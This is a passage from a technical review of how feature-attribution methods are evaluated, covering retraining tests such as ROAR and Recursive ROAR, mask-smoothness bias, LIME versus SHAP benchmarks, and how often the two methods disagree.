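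Updating only the last layer also brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. When 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images were removed at random, accuracy was 63.3% with full retraining but only 19.1% with KAFT-C. The layers that KAFT-C leaves unchanged still extract little useful information from the damaged images. However, KAFT-C keeps the tested network closer to the one that was explained.

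### Does keeping features separate good methods from bad ones?

Hooker and colleagues rejected the keep test because it put the best and worst methods only about 7 points apart, compared with almost 60 points for ROAR. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed two kinds of scores. The sign issue affects plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, but not VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which never give negative scores. This makes the gap between the two groups look larger under ROAR.

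The ImageNet results partly support this reply. Among the three base methods with signed scores, the best and worst are 3.6 points apart under ROAR and 3.4 points apart in the keep test, so neither test separates them well. In Cai and colleagues' own results for STL10, the keep test separates the three methods by about 12 points and ROAR by about 5.

But signs can't explain most of the 60-point gap. When Hooker and colleagues squared plain gradients without averaging over noisy copies, accuracy at 90% removal fell by only about 5 points. Something else about VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared must explain the rest of their lead.

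### Judging a test by its agreement with theory

Cai and colleagues treat the success of Integrated Gradients as a sign that their tests work. They expected it to beat SmoothGrad because it measures each feature against an explicit baseline, and they expected SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it averages out noise. The keep tests produced this order and ROAR did not.

This argument is partly circular. Researchers need tests like ROAR because a method with attractive theoretical properties may still explain a real network badly. If we accept a test because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, we can't use that test as evidence that Integrated Gradients is best. The test may also favor Integrated Gradients because it replaces pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses.

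The case against ROAR doesn't depend on this expectation, because the duck and gull example shows that negative features can distort the result whichever attribution method is best. In their keep tests on ImageNet, Cai and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that Integrated Gradients barely differed from random on Swin, a network based on the transformer architecture. The area between the method's keep and removal curves was only 3.31 with Swin, compared with 21.50 with ResNet-50.

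Cai and colleagues attribute this result to the method rather than the test. They describe cancellation as one possible cause. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from (0, 0), along which the output is always 0. Both features therefore score 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. A version that adds noise to the path scored 30.05 on Swin, which is consistent with this explanation. Cai and colleagues also found images in which Integrated Gradients gave high scores to uninformative regions.

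Their explanation may be right, but they applied the standard unevenly. When ROAR's results conflicted with theory, they concluded that ROAR was distorted, but when KAFT-C's results did, they looked for a fault in Integrated Gradients, giving a separate reason in each case. A stronger check would use cases where the evaluator already knows which features the model relies on.

### The bias towards blurred masks

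The shape of a mask can also lower accuracy without any help from the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing the same share of an image at random. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle. They retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with these results:

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random block |
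|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels leaves some in every part of the bird, and neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can still recover most of the picture. A large block can hide the whole bird, so ROAR rates a ranking that puts a randomly placed block first as excellent, even though that ranking contains no information about the network or the photograph.

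Song and colleagues then asked whether attribution methods could gain from the same effect. Before using attribution maps to choose pixels, they blurred them with either a Gaussian filter, which averages nearby scores, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the image or the network, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the network to the map.

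The blurred maps nevertheless did better in most tests. Song and colleagues used three image datasets, nine attribution or baseline maps and removal rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, which makes 81 comparisons for each test and filter:

| Test | Gaussian blur lowered accuracy | Max-pooling lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts record only the direction of the change in average accuracy, and some of the differences were small. Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results. This fits the explanation, because Grad-CAM's maps come from a coarse inner layer of the network and are already smooth before blurring.

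ROAD doesn't remove the bias and may add to it, because it fills in missing pixels by averaging their neighbours. This can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly, so scattered masks would remove very little information, but it can't restore a bird's head from the sky around it.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which an attribution map scores better after losing all its information about the model. An image has two independent pixels, and its label equals the first. The map highlights one pixel or the other, depending on the model, and removing the highlighted pixel erases the information about the label half of the time. If we process every map so that it highlights the first pixel, the maps no longer depend on the model, but removal now erases that information every time, so the ROAR score improves.

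An improvement after blurring isn't always spurious, however. Raw gradients are noisy, and averaging them over a small area may estimate that area's importance better. By the data processing inequality, blurring can't add information to a map, but it may still improve the ranking by reducing noise. The random block is stronger evidence of bias because it has no signal to clean up.

### What this means for VarGrad

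VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored clearly best in the original ROAR experiments, and smooth masks could explain part of their success. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map and is low for blurry maps. Across methods that included VarGrad, smoother methods consistently scored better, and total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal rate.

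The original ROAR experiments used random pixels and an edge filter as controls. Random pixels are scattered and edges are thin, so neither control shows how far accuracy falls when a mask covers solid regions chosen without using the network.

VarGrad may still find important pixels. Objects in photographs occupy connected regions, so a method that correctly finds the object will tend to produce smooth masks too. The correlation therefore can't show whether VarGrad scores well because its masks are smooth or because it finds important pixels. A better control would keep VarGrad's smoothness but remove its information about the image, for example by masking each photograph with the VarGrad map of a different one. If accuracy fell nearly as far as it does with the correct maps, mask shape would explain most of VarGrad's lead.

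VarGrad also did less well when Rong and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10. When they filled the removed pixels with the average colour, Integrated Gradients alone did better than its VarGrad version. When they used Noisy Linear Imputation instead, the VarGrad version came last of the four rankings based on Integrated Gradients.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to every ROAR score. Readers can then see when a good score may come from smoothness, but not how much of the score to discount. The evidence comes from images, and the bias may take a different form in text, where a mask has no two-dimensional shape.

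### Recursive ROAR for text

In text, redundant words are a more obvious problem. Suppose a short film review contains both "great" and "liked", and a model relies on "great" to recognise that the review is positive. If "liked" is ranked low, it remains in the review after "great" is removed, and a retrained model can use it without losing accuracy.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which updates the ranking after each removal. It first replaces the top 10% of the words in each text with a neutral placeholder, to preserve the text's length. It then trains a new model, uses it to recompute the importance of the remaining words, replaces the next 10%, and repeats. In the example, the second model would rely on "liked", so that word would be replaced next.

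Madsen and colleagues checked Recursive ROAR on the artificial data from the original ROAR paper, where 4 of the 16 features are informative and can replace one another. They ranked the features by the weights of a linear model. With this ranking, Recursive ROAR gave exactly the same accuracy curve as the true order of importance, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

To compare methods across tasks, they reduce each accuracy curve to one number, the relative area between curves:

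RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word hidden)

A score of 100% means accuracy immediately fell to the level seen when the whole text is hidden. A score of 0 means the method did no better than random overall, and a negative score means it did worse.

Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets, with an older type of network (an LSTM) and with RoBERTa, a transformer. The table shows the scores for two of the measures on three of the tasks, in per cent:

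| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Questions about made-up stories (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No measure was best for every model and task. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was worse than random for the LSTM but the best measure for RoBERTa. Some of the scores are very uncertain, especially for bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, where the interval for Integrated Gradients runs from about −77 to −10. Still, the results suggest that a ranking of methods from one model and task may not apply to another. They also raise doubts about whether Integrated Gradients is worth the extra computation, which was about 50 times that of plain gradients in these tests.

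Re-ranking changed some of the results. On a set of long medical records about diabetes, plain gradients passed Recursive ROAR but not ordinary ROAR. Hiding 10% of the words at a time can still leave redundant words behind within a step. When Madsen and colleagues hid one word at a time, they reached the same conclusions, although the scores changed.

Removal can still reveal the label in Recursive ROAR. If "bad" is strong evidence for a negative review, the procedure hides it in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones. A new model can then treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review, just as the new network used water to recognise gulls. Madsen and colleagues blame this for a slight rise in accuracy on bAbI-3 when 60% of the words were hidden. They argue that the leak can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. This applies only to removal tests, because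 in a keep test the higher accuracy would improve the score.

The procedure also requires computing importance scores for every word in every training text and recomputing them after each round. Madsen and colleagues ruled out SHAP for this reason.

### The retrained model is not the one explained

All the tests that retrain a network have a more basic problem, which is that the explanation describes one trained model and the accuracy is measured on another. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) turns this objection into two requirements. The test should not change the model that the explanation describes or the distribution of the inputs. ROAR breaks the first requirement by retraining. The deletion test keeps the model but breaks the second by feeding it damaged images.

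Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too, so the ranking is probably good. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model didn't use those inputs or other inputs contain the same information.

The random block undermines the first part of this defence. Removing it lowered accuracy on CUB-200 to 5%, although its position did not depend on what any network had learned. The drop shows that the removed pixels contained information about the species, and the original network probably used some of it. But the drop is not evidence that the ranking explains the network, because the ranking would have selected the same block even if the network had relied on something else. A large drop is good evidence for an explanation only if a mask of similar shape, chosen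 without using the model, causes a smaller drop.

If a model is known to ignore some inputs, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing those inputs before the test. This works in the small model. If we delete column E first, the order D, A, B, C beats random removal from the second step on, whereas it lost at every step when E was available. But the tester has to know already that the model ignores E, and people use explanations partly to find that out.

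Recursive ROAR moves further from the original model than ordinary ROAR, which takes its whole ranking from that model. After the first round, the recursive scores describe the retrained models, so in the small model, E would move to the top of the ranking even though the original formula never uses it. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test can't evaluate the explanations of one specific model. It evaluates how well a method works for an architecture on a task, and the spread of results over repeated training runs indicates what to expect from a single model.

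That is useful to someone choosing an attribution method for a new project, but less useful to an auditor judging explanations of a credit model already in use. The auditor could use ROAD, which scores the original model, or KAFT-C, which changes only the model's last layer. Both still run largely unchanged networks on altered inputs, so some distribution shift remains.

Yang and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by training a model to respond to a planted trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. The evaluator then knows which pixels control the prediction and can check whether an explanation identifies them, without retraining the model. However, Madsen and colleagues point out, for triggers planted in text, that a model may behave very differently on inputs that contain the trigger than on ordinary ones.

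## LIME and SHAP tested against known answers and by retraining

Researchers usually compare LIME and SHAP by testing them on problems where the important features are already known, or by removing the features each method ranks highest and measuring the effect. SHAP performs better more often, but its advantage depends on the data, the scoring rule and the version of SHAP. A result for KernelSHAP, for example, may not hold for DeepSHAP.

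### Recovering the words a simple model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME against known answers in 2016, a year before Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and let each model use at most ten words per review. Both kinds of model are readable, so the researchers knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME could name ten words per review and found, on average, more than 90% of the right ones for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

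This score counts the correct words LIME finds but doesn't penalise it for extra ones. If a tree used four words to classify a review, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The score also ignores the size and order of the weights. But the correct answers came from the models, so the result shows that LIME found the words they used. Many later tests take their correct answers from the data instead, which is a weaker standard.

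### Data generated by a known rule

*AGOP-IxG*, a May 2026 preprint by Katakam, compares LIME with DeepSHAP (as implemented in the SHAP package's DeepExplainer) on artificial data. Each dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula scores each class using a few of the features, and each row's label is the class with the highest score after some random noise is added. In the linear dataset, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse nonlinear dataset also uses five features, in terms such as sin(x₀) and x₁². The interaction dataset uses six, mostly in products such as x₀x₁.

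Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared the explanations with true scores calculated from the formula:

| Data | Rank correlation with true scores, LIME | Rank correlation with true scores, DeepSHAP | Share of true top features found, LIME | Share of true top features found, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.915 | 0.801 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.423 | 0.515 |
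| Interactions | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.367 | 0.478 |

The figures are averages over four runs, each with new data and a new network. On the linear data, LIME's lead in rank correlation is about as large as the variation between runs. On the other two datasets, DeepSHAP's lead is many times larger than that variation. LIME did little better than chance at finding the top six features in the interaction data. Picking six of the 20 features at random would find 30% of them on average.

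LIME's default sampling probably explains much of its trouble with products of features. In the term x₀x₁, raising x₀ increases the score when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative. For tabular data, LIME by default samples across the whole range of the training data, so these effects nearly cancel and the surrogate gives both features small weights. A narrower kernel might have helped, but Katakam deliberately ran every method with fixed default settings, as an automated system would.

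### What counts as the true score

The rank correlations look worse than they are, because even a very good explanation couldn't have reached 1. In the linear data, 15 of the 20 features have a true score of zero, but LIME and DeepSHAP typically give them small, unequal scores, which ranks features that should be tied. A method that did this but perfectly ranked the five features with nonzero true scores would reach only about 0.76, so LIME's 0.696 is close to the practical maximum.

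The answer key also depends on one definition of importance. For the nonlinear datasets, Katakam multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the class score at that point. Suppose the score is x₀x₁ + x₂, and the input has x₀ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8. The true scores are then 1, 1 and 0.8. If the features are independent and average 0, the exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, because x₀ and x₁ share the credit for their product. An exact SHAP calculation would therefore rank x₂ first, which would be a mistake according to the answer key. For the small model f = 12ABC + 5D, the same key gives A a score of 12 and D a score of 5, while SHAP with a baseline of zeros gives A 4 and D 5.

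Katakam's preprint also proposes a new attribution method, which multiplies feature values by filtered slopes. This method had the highest rank correlation on all three datasets. It resembles the answer key, but that can't fully explain its success, because a version without the filter did worse than DeepSHAP on every dataset.

### When the model learns a different rule

An answer key based on the data is right for a trained model only if the model learned the rule that generated the data. In the small example, E is a copy of D, so a network could learn to use E instead of D. An evaluator who assumed the network had learned the original formula would then mark a faithful explanation wrong for crediting E.

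The same problem can occur in Katakam's linear data even though no feature is a copy of another. A row's label depends only on which of the three class scores is highest. Suppose a feature had a weight of 1.5 in all three scores. Raising the feature's value would raise all three scores equally and never change the label, so a network could ignore the feature without losing accuracy. The answer key would still assign it importance, because the key uses only the weights for the winning class.

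Katakam's networks must also have fitted some of the random noise as well as the rule, perhaps by using features that have no part in the rule. They matched every training label, including those the noise had changed, which a network that had learned only the rule would have got wrong. Their accuracy on new rows was between 84% and 92%.

This makes it hard to interpret another of Katakam's measures, the share of an explanation's total score that goes to irrelevant features. On the interaction data, that share was 63% for LIME and 50% for DeepSHAP. Katakam left out misclassified rows because a network may use different features to reach a wrong answer. But a network can also rely partly on irrelevant features when its answer is right, and an explanation that credits them would then be faithful. The figures therefore don't show how much of either share is a mistake.

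### Answer keys computed from the trained model

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by calculating the answer key from the trained model. They generate the features artificially, so they know exactly how the features depend on one another and can compute the model's exact Shapley values under conditional removal. This is rarely possible with real data. Two of their datasets imitate real records of wine quality and forest fires.

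They also use a second answer key. For each feature, they calculate how far the model's average output moves from the prediction when that feature is redrawn to fit the others. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the two keys:

| Model and data | Shapley values, LIME | Shapley values, SHAP | Single-feature effects, LIME | Single-feature effects, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
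| Neural network, artificial data | 0.711 | 0.810 | 0.524 | 0.651 |
| Decision tree, simulated wine data | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| Decision tree, simulated fire data | 0.779 | 0.870 | 0.449 | 0.571 |

Liu and colleagues label this version "SHAP" and list it separately from a brute-force KernelSHAP and from SHAPR, the conditional method of Aas and colleagues. SHAP has an advantage when the answer key consists of Shapley values, yet LIME comes within about 0.1 of SHAP. The single-feature results are better evidence for SHAP, because their answer key doesn't use the Shapley formula.

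The two methods almost tied on a third measure, which adds random noise to the features and checks how well the scores predict the change in output. Strong correlations between features made most methods less accurate. When Liu and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.99, LIME's agreement with the single-feature effects fell by as much as 90%.

### Removing features without retraining

Removal tests can use real data because they don't require knowing the correct explanation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) used deletion and insertion tests, with replacement values from a reference row, to compare LIME with KernelSHAP. The explained models were neural networks that predict house prices in Bangalore and the mass produced in electron collisions at the CERN particle physics laboratory. The score is the area between the resulting curve and a straight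 line, measured so that higher is better in both tests. A random ordering of the features should score about zero on average when the two tests are combined.

| Data and reference | Insertion, LIME | Insertion, KernelSHAP | Deletion, LIME | Deletion, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, a similar house | 0.499 | 0.628 | 0.395 | 0.423 |
| Collisions, a similar collision | 17.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
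| Collisions, the average collision | 11.9 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 7.6 |

KernelSHAP did better every time, but its lead depended on the reference. When the reference was a real and similar collision, LIME scored almost as well. When it was the average of all collisions, KernelSHAP scored about twice as high on insertion and five times as high on deletion. This average could not be a real event, because its particles have almost no charge. Both methods used the same reference as the test, so a mismatch between the explanation and the test doesn't account for LIME's poor result. *Explainable AI for Trees*, the TreeSHAP paper, also varies what replaces a removed feature, with versions of its tests that mask, resample or impute the missing values.

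KernelSHAP also did better on faithfulness in a broader comparison, though its advantage is less clear than it first appears. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. The researchers explained predictions from logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, then grouped the results by the model's performance and by whether all three models had classified the row correctly.

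Pereira and colleagues mainly measured whether features with high scores also change the prediction most when altered, with 1 as the best possible result. KernelSHAP had a higher average than LIME in 19 of the 20 groups. For rows that every model classified correctly, KernelSHAP's group averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 and LIME's from −0.08 to 0.28. Feature ablation did far better, with averages from 0.81 to 0.94, but they point out that it works in much the same way as the measure. When they instead removed features in order of importance, the averages for LIME and KernelSHAP differed by at most about 0.03.

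LIME's explanations were more stable than KernelSHAP's under small changes to the input. For correctly classified rows, the average change in the explanation was between 0.12 and 0.45 for LIME and between 0.99 and 1.40 for KernelSHAP. The settings may account for part of this difference. Pereira and colleagues set LIME's kernel width to only 0.1. By the formula in the LIME package, a copy at a distance of 1 from the original would then have a weight of about 10⁻²². With so little weight on most copies, the penalty in LIME's regression could pull the surrogate's coefficients towards zero, which would make the explanations both stable and unfaithful.

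KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage because it had only 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. A regression on 200 samples can't determine 1,776 scores, and even with 93 features there are only about two samples per feature. Some of KernelSHAP's instability is therefore probably sampling error, which more model calls would reduce.

In other recent comparisons, LIME scored higher than SHAP or about the same. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) averages its results over groups of models that predict about equally well. On California house prices, its rank-based faithfulness score was 0.711 for LIME and 0.626 for SHAP. On wine quality, it was 0.313 for LIME and 0.290 for SHAP, compared with about 0 for random attributions. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found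 almost no difference between the two methods on boosted trees, where both scored about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) also used artificial data, but its results differ from Katakam's. LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79 on linear data. On nonlinear data, LIME scored 0.66 and SHAP 0.62. On data where different rules applied in different regions, SHAP scored 0.86 and LIME 0.79. Random attributions scored between 0.56 and 0.65, so the useful range was narrow, and the uncertainty intervals for LIME and SHAP overlapped on all three datasets. These three papers label the method only as SHAP in their results, so they are harder to compare with tests of KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP.

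### ROAR applied to LIME and SHAP

Few researchers have put both LIME and SHAP through ROAR. Katakam did so on two real datasets, and Liu and colleagues did so on artificial ones:

| Data | LIME | SHAP | Random ranking | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (Katakam, DeepSHAP) | 0.3951 | 0.3974 | Not reported | Lower |
| Credit Default (Katakam, DeepSHAP) | 0.3743 | 0.3755 | Not reported | Lower |
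| Artificial data, neural network (Liu and colleagues) | 0.432 | 0.455 | 0.380 | Higher |
| Simulated wine data, decision tree (Liu and colleagues) | 0.738 | 0.780 | 0.698 | Higher |
| Simulated fire data, decision tree (Liu and colleagues) | 0.616 | 0.615 | 0.575 | Higher |

Katakam reports the area under the accuracy curve as the share of removed features rises from 0 to 50%. Dividing this area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy over that range. On Adult Income, a census dataset, the average is 79.0% with LIME's ranking and 79.5% with DeepSHAP's. On Credit Default, a dataset of credit card customers, the averages are 74.9% and 75.1%. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, so LIME has the advantage, but by half a percentage point or less, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

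We can learn little about individual explanations from this near-tie, because Katakam averaged each method's scores into a single ranking per dataset and then removed the same columns from every row. Two methods can produce the same average ranking and still disagree about most applicants. Katakam also computed LIME's ranking from only 500 training rows, but DeepSHAP's from the whole training set.

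The lack of a random ranking is a more serious problem. Katakam concludes that all five methods in the test identify comparably important features, but the methods would also tie if none of them did better than chance.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of what the retrained networks lost on the credit data. About 78% of the customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" is right about 78% of the time. Katakam's network reached only 77.4% with all 23 features. Because it did no better than a constant guess to begin with, a further fall to 75% doesn't show which features contained useful information.

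Many of the 104 features in the Adult Income data are redundant. Each category of a variable such as occupation has its own yes/no column, so a network can work out one missing column from the others. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to about 82% after Katakam removed the top 5–10% of features by DeepSHAP's ranking. Katakam attributes this to correlated features substituting for the removed ones. That can explain why accuracy didn't fall, but not why it rose. It is more likely that the original network had overfitted and that having fewer features reduced the overfitting.

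Liu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with a random ranking, and both beat it on average in all three tests. SHAP's lead over LIME on the artificial data was smaller than the variation between trials, and the two tied on the fire data. SHAP had a somewhat clearer lead on the wine data.

On the wine data, SHAPR's scores were the closest to the true Shapley values of all the methods tested, with a correlation of 0.945. Yet its ROAR score was 0.549, well below the 0.698 for a random ranking. More accurate Shapley values therefore don't guarantee a better ROAR score, as the small model also showed.

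Hama and colleagues ran ROAR on KernelSHAP but not on LIME, because retraining takes so much computation. To their surprise, the error rose almost linearly as they removed more features. Removing the features KernelSHAP ranked highest raised the error about as much as removing the ones it ranked lowest. They suggest that KernelSHAP may have failed to find the important features, or that the remaining features could replace them. The second explanation is plausible for the CERN data, where 8 of the 16 features can be calculated from the other 8. KernelSHAP also did well on the same data when they tested the original network without retraining.

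DeepSHAP did poorly on photographs as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 70% of the pixels by DeepSHAP's ranking. ROAR's bias towards smooth masks may partly explain this, since DeepSHAP's maps are fine-grained. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, its result improved to match the best in the test. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSHAP also scored poorly on ImageNet when they inserted or deleted pixels without retraining.

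Zhang, Li and colleagues tested LIME only on film reviews, not on images. They hid random words and compared the change in the model's output with the total score of the hidden words. LIME did well, but they did not run DeepSHAP on the reviews.

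## How often LIME and SHAP disagree, and why

An analyst who runs both LIME and SHAP on a single prediction may get two conflicting lists of important features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always explain a prediction with more than one method, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into some form of disagreement.

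### Measures of disagreement

All but one of the interviewees thought that the scores themselves were not directly comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose, for example, that LIME and SHAP explain why a model gave a loan applicant a high risk of default:

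| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Past bankruptcy | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The first four measures compare only the top k features, and here k is 3. All six rank features by the absolute value of their scores.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear on both lists | 3/3 |
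| Sign agreement | Share that appear on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

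The two explanations contradict each other about whether the bankruptcy raised the risk, despite a seemingly reassuring rank correlation of 0.8. One interviewee described nearly the same conflict, in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. Two were tables. COMPAS has 7 features for each of 4,937 defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. They also explained the predictions of an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic and a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise can explain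 little of the disagreement.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on the photographs, with a feature agreement of 0.95, sign agreement of 0.92, rank agreement of 0.85 and rank correlation of 0.90. But the parts they scored were regions from hand-drawn outlines of objects, so each photograph probably had only a few, which makes agreement easier.

Agreement was much lower on the news sentences. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4. For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. They disagreed at least as much about the neural networks as about the logistic regressions.

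These figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which differs between datasets. COMPAS has seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three. Feature agreement there can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. In the text data, the average sentence had about 44 words, so two random rankings would put the same word in a given position only about 2% of the time. A rank agreement of 0.1 there is low, but still several times what chance would produce.

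Recent studies also found disagreement, although they measured different things. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German Credit and found similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking-account status. For other features, the methods sometimes differed in the direction or size of the effect. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) ran KernelSHAP and LIME on a readable model whose exact global importances were available. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the exact one (by Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of features), while LIME's levelled off at about 0.63 however many samples it used. LIME's top ten shared about six features with the true top ten (a Jaccard index of 0.45).

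### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, in 68% of cases participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

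When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was the most popular choice, picked in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. Participants usually said they chose it because it suits tabular data, was familiar or had a better theory. Across all methods, about a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Neither kind of reason depends on what the network computed. Choosing by intuition also defeats one purpose of an explanation, which is to reveal when a model has learned something unexpected.

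Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had seen explanation methods disagree in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would measure faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is based on these 12 of 14 people.

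### Three choices behind a score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, offer a way to trace such conflicts to their source. They show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, all measure what happens when features are removed, and that three choices define each method:

- Removal: what replaces the absent features.
- Behaviour: which quantity the method tracks as features disappear, such as one prediction or the model's average error.
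- Summary: how the method turns the results for many sets of features into one score for each.

LIME and SHAP usually both explain a model's output for one input, but they summarise the effects of removing features differently. LIME fits a weighted sum, and SHAP computes Shapley values. With their usual settings for tabular data, they also remove features differently. KernelSHAP replaces a removed feature's value with values drawn from the data, whereas LIME draws replacements from the bins or categories that the original value does not belong to.

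Covert and colleagues argue that this version of LIME doesn't fully remove a feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value. With a yes/no feature, for example, LIME replaces a 1 with a 0 and a 0 with a 1, so two inputs that differ only in that feature get different replacements, even though the feature is supposed to be absent from both.

The small model f = 12ABC + 5D shows the effect of each choice separately. The first row of the table is the baseline, and each of the other rows changes one choice. All scores are for the input where all five features equal 1.

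| Choice changed | Setting | A, B and C (each) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SHAP, absent features set to 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Removal | Marginal | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Removal | Conditional | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Behaviour | Whether f is at least 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary | LIME, equal weights | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Summary | LIME, package's default kernel | 3.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Summary | LIME, very narrow kernel | 12 | 5 | 0 |
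| Parts | A, B and C treated as one part | 12 (together) | 5 | 0 |

The behaviour row is new. The output reaches 10 only when A, B and C are all 1, so those three share the credit and D gets none. The last row is not one of the three choices, which all start from a fixed list of features.

In practice, an analyst who compares the two packages changes more than one choice at once. LIME with its default kernel gives A a score of 3.6 and D a score of 5, while SHAP with marginal removal gives them 3.5 and 2.5. The scores for A nearly match by coincidence, because the kernel lowers A's score from 4 to 3.6 and marginal removal lowers it from 4 to 3.5. The gap for D comes entirely from the removal rule.

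### Different neighbourhoods

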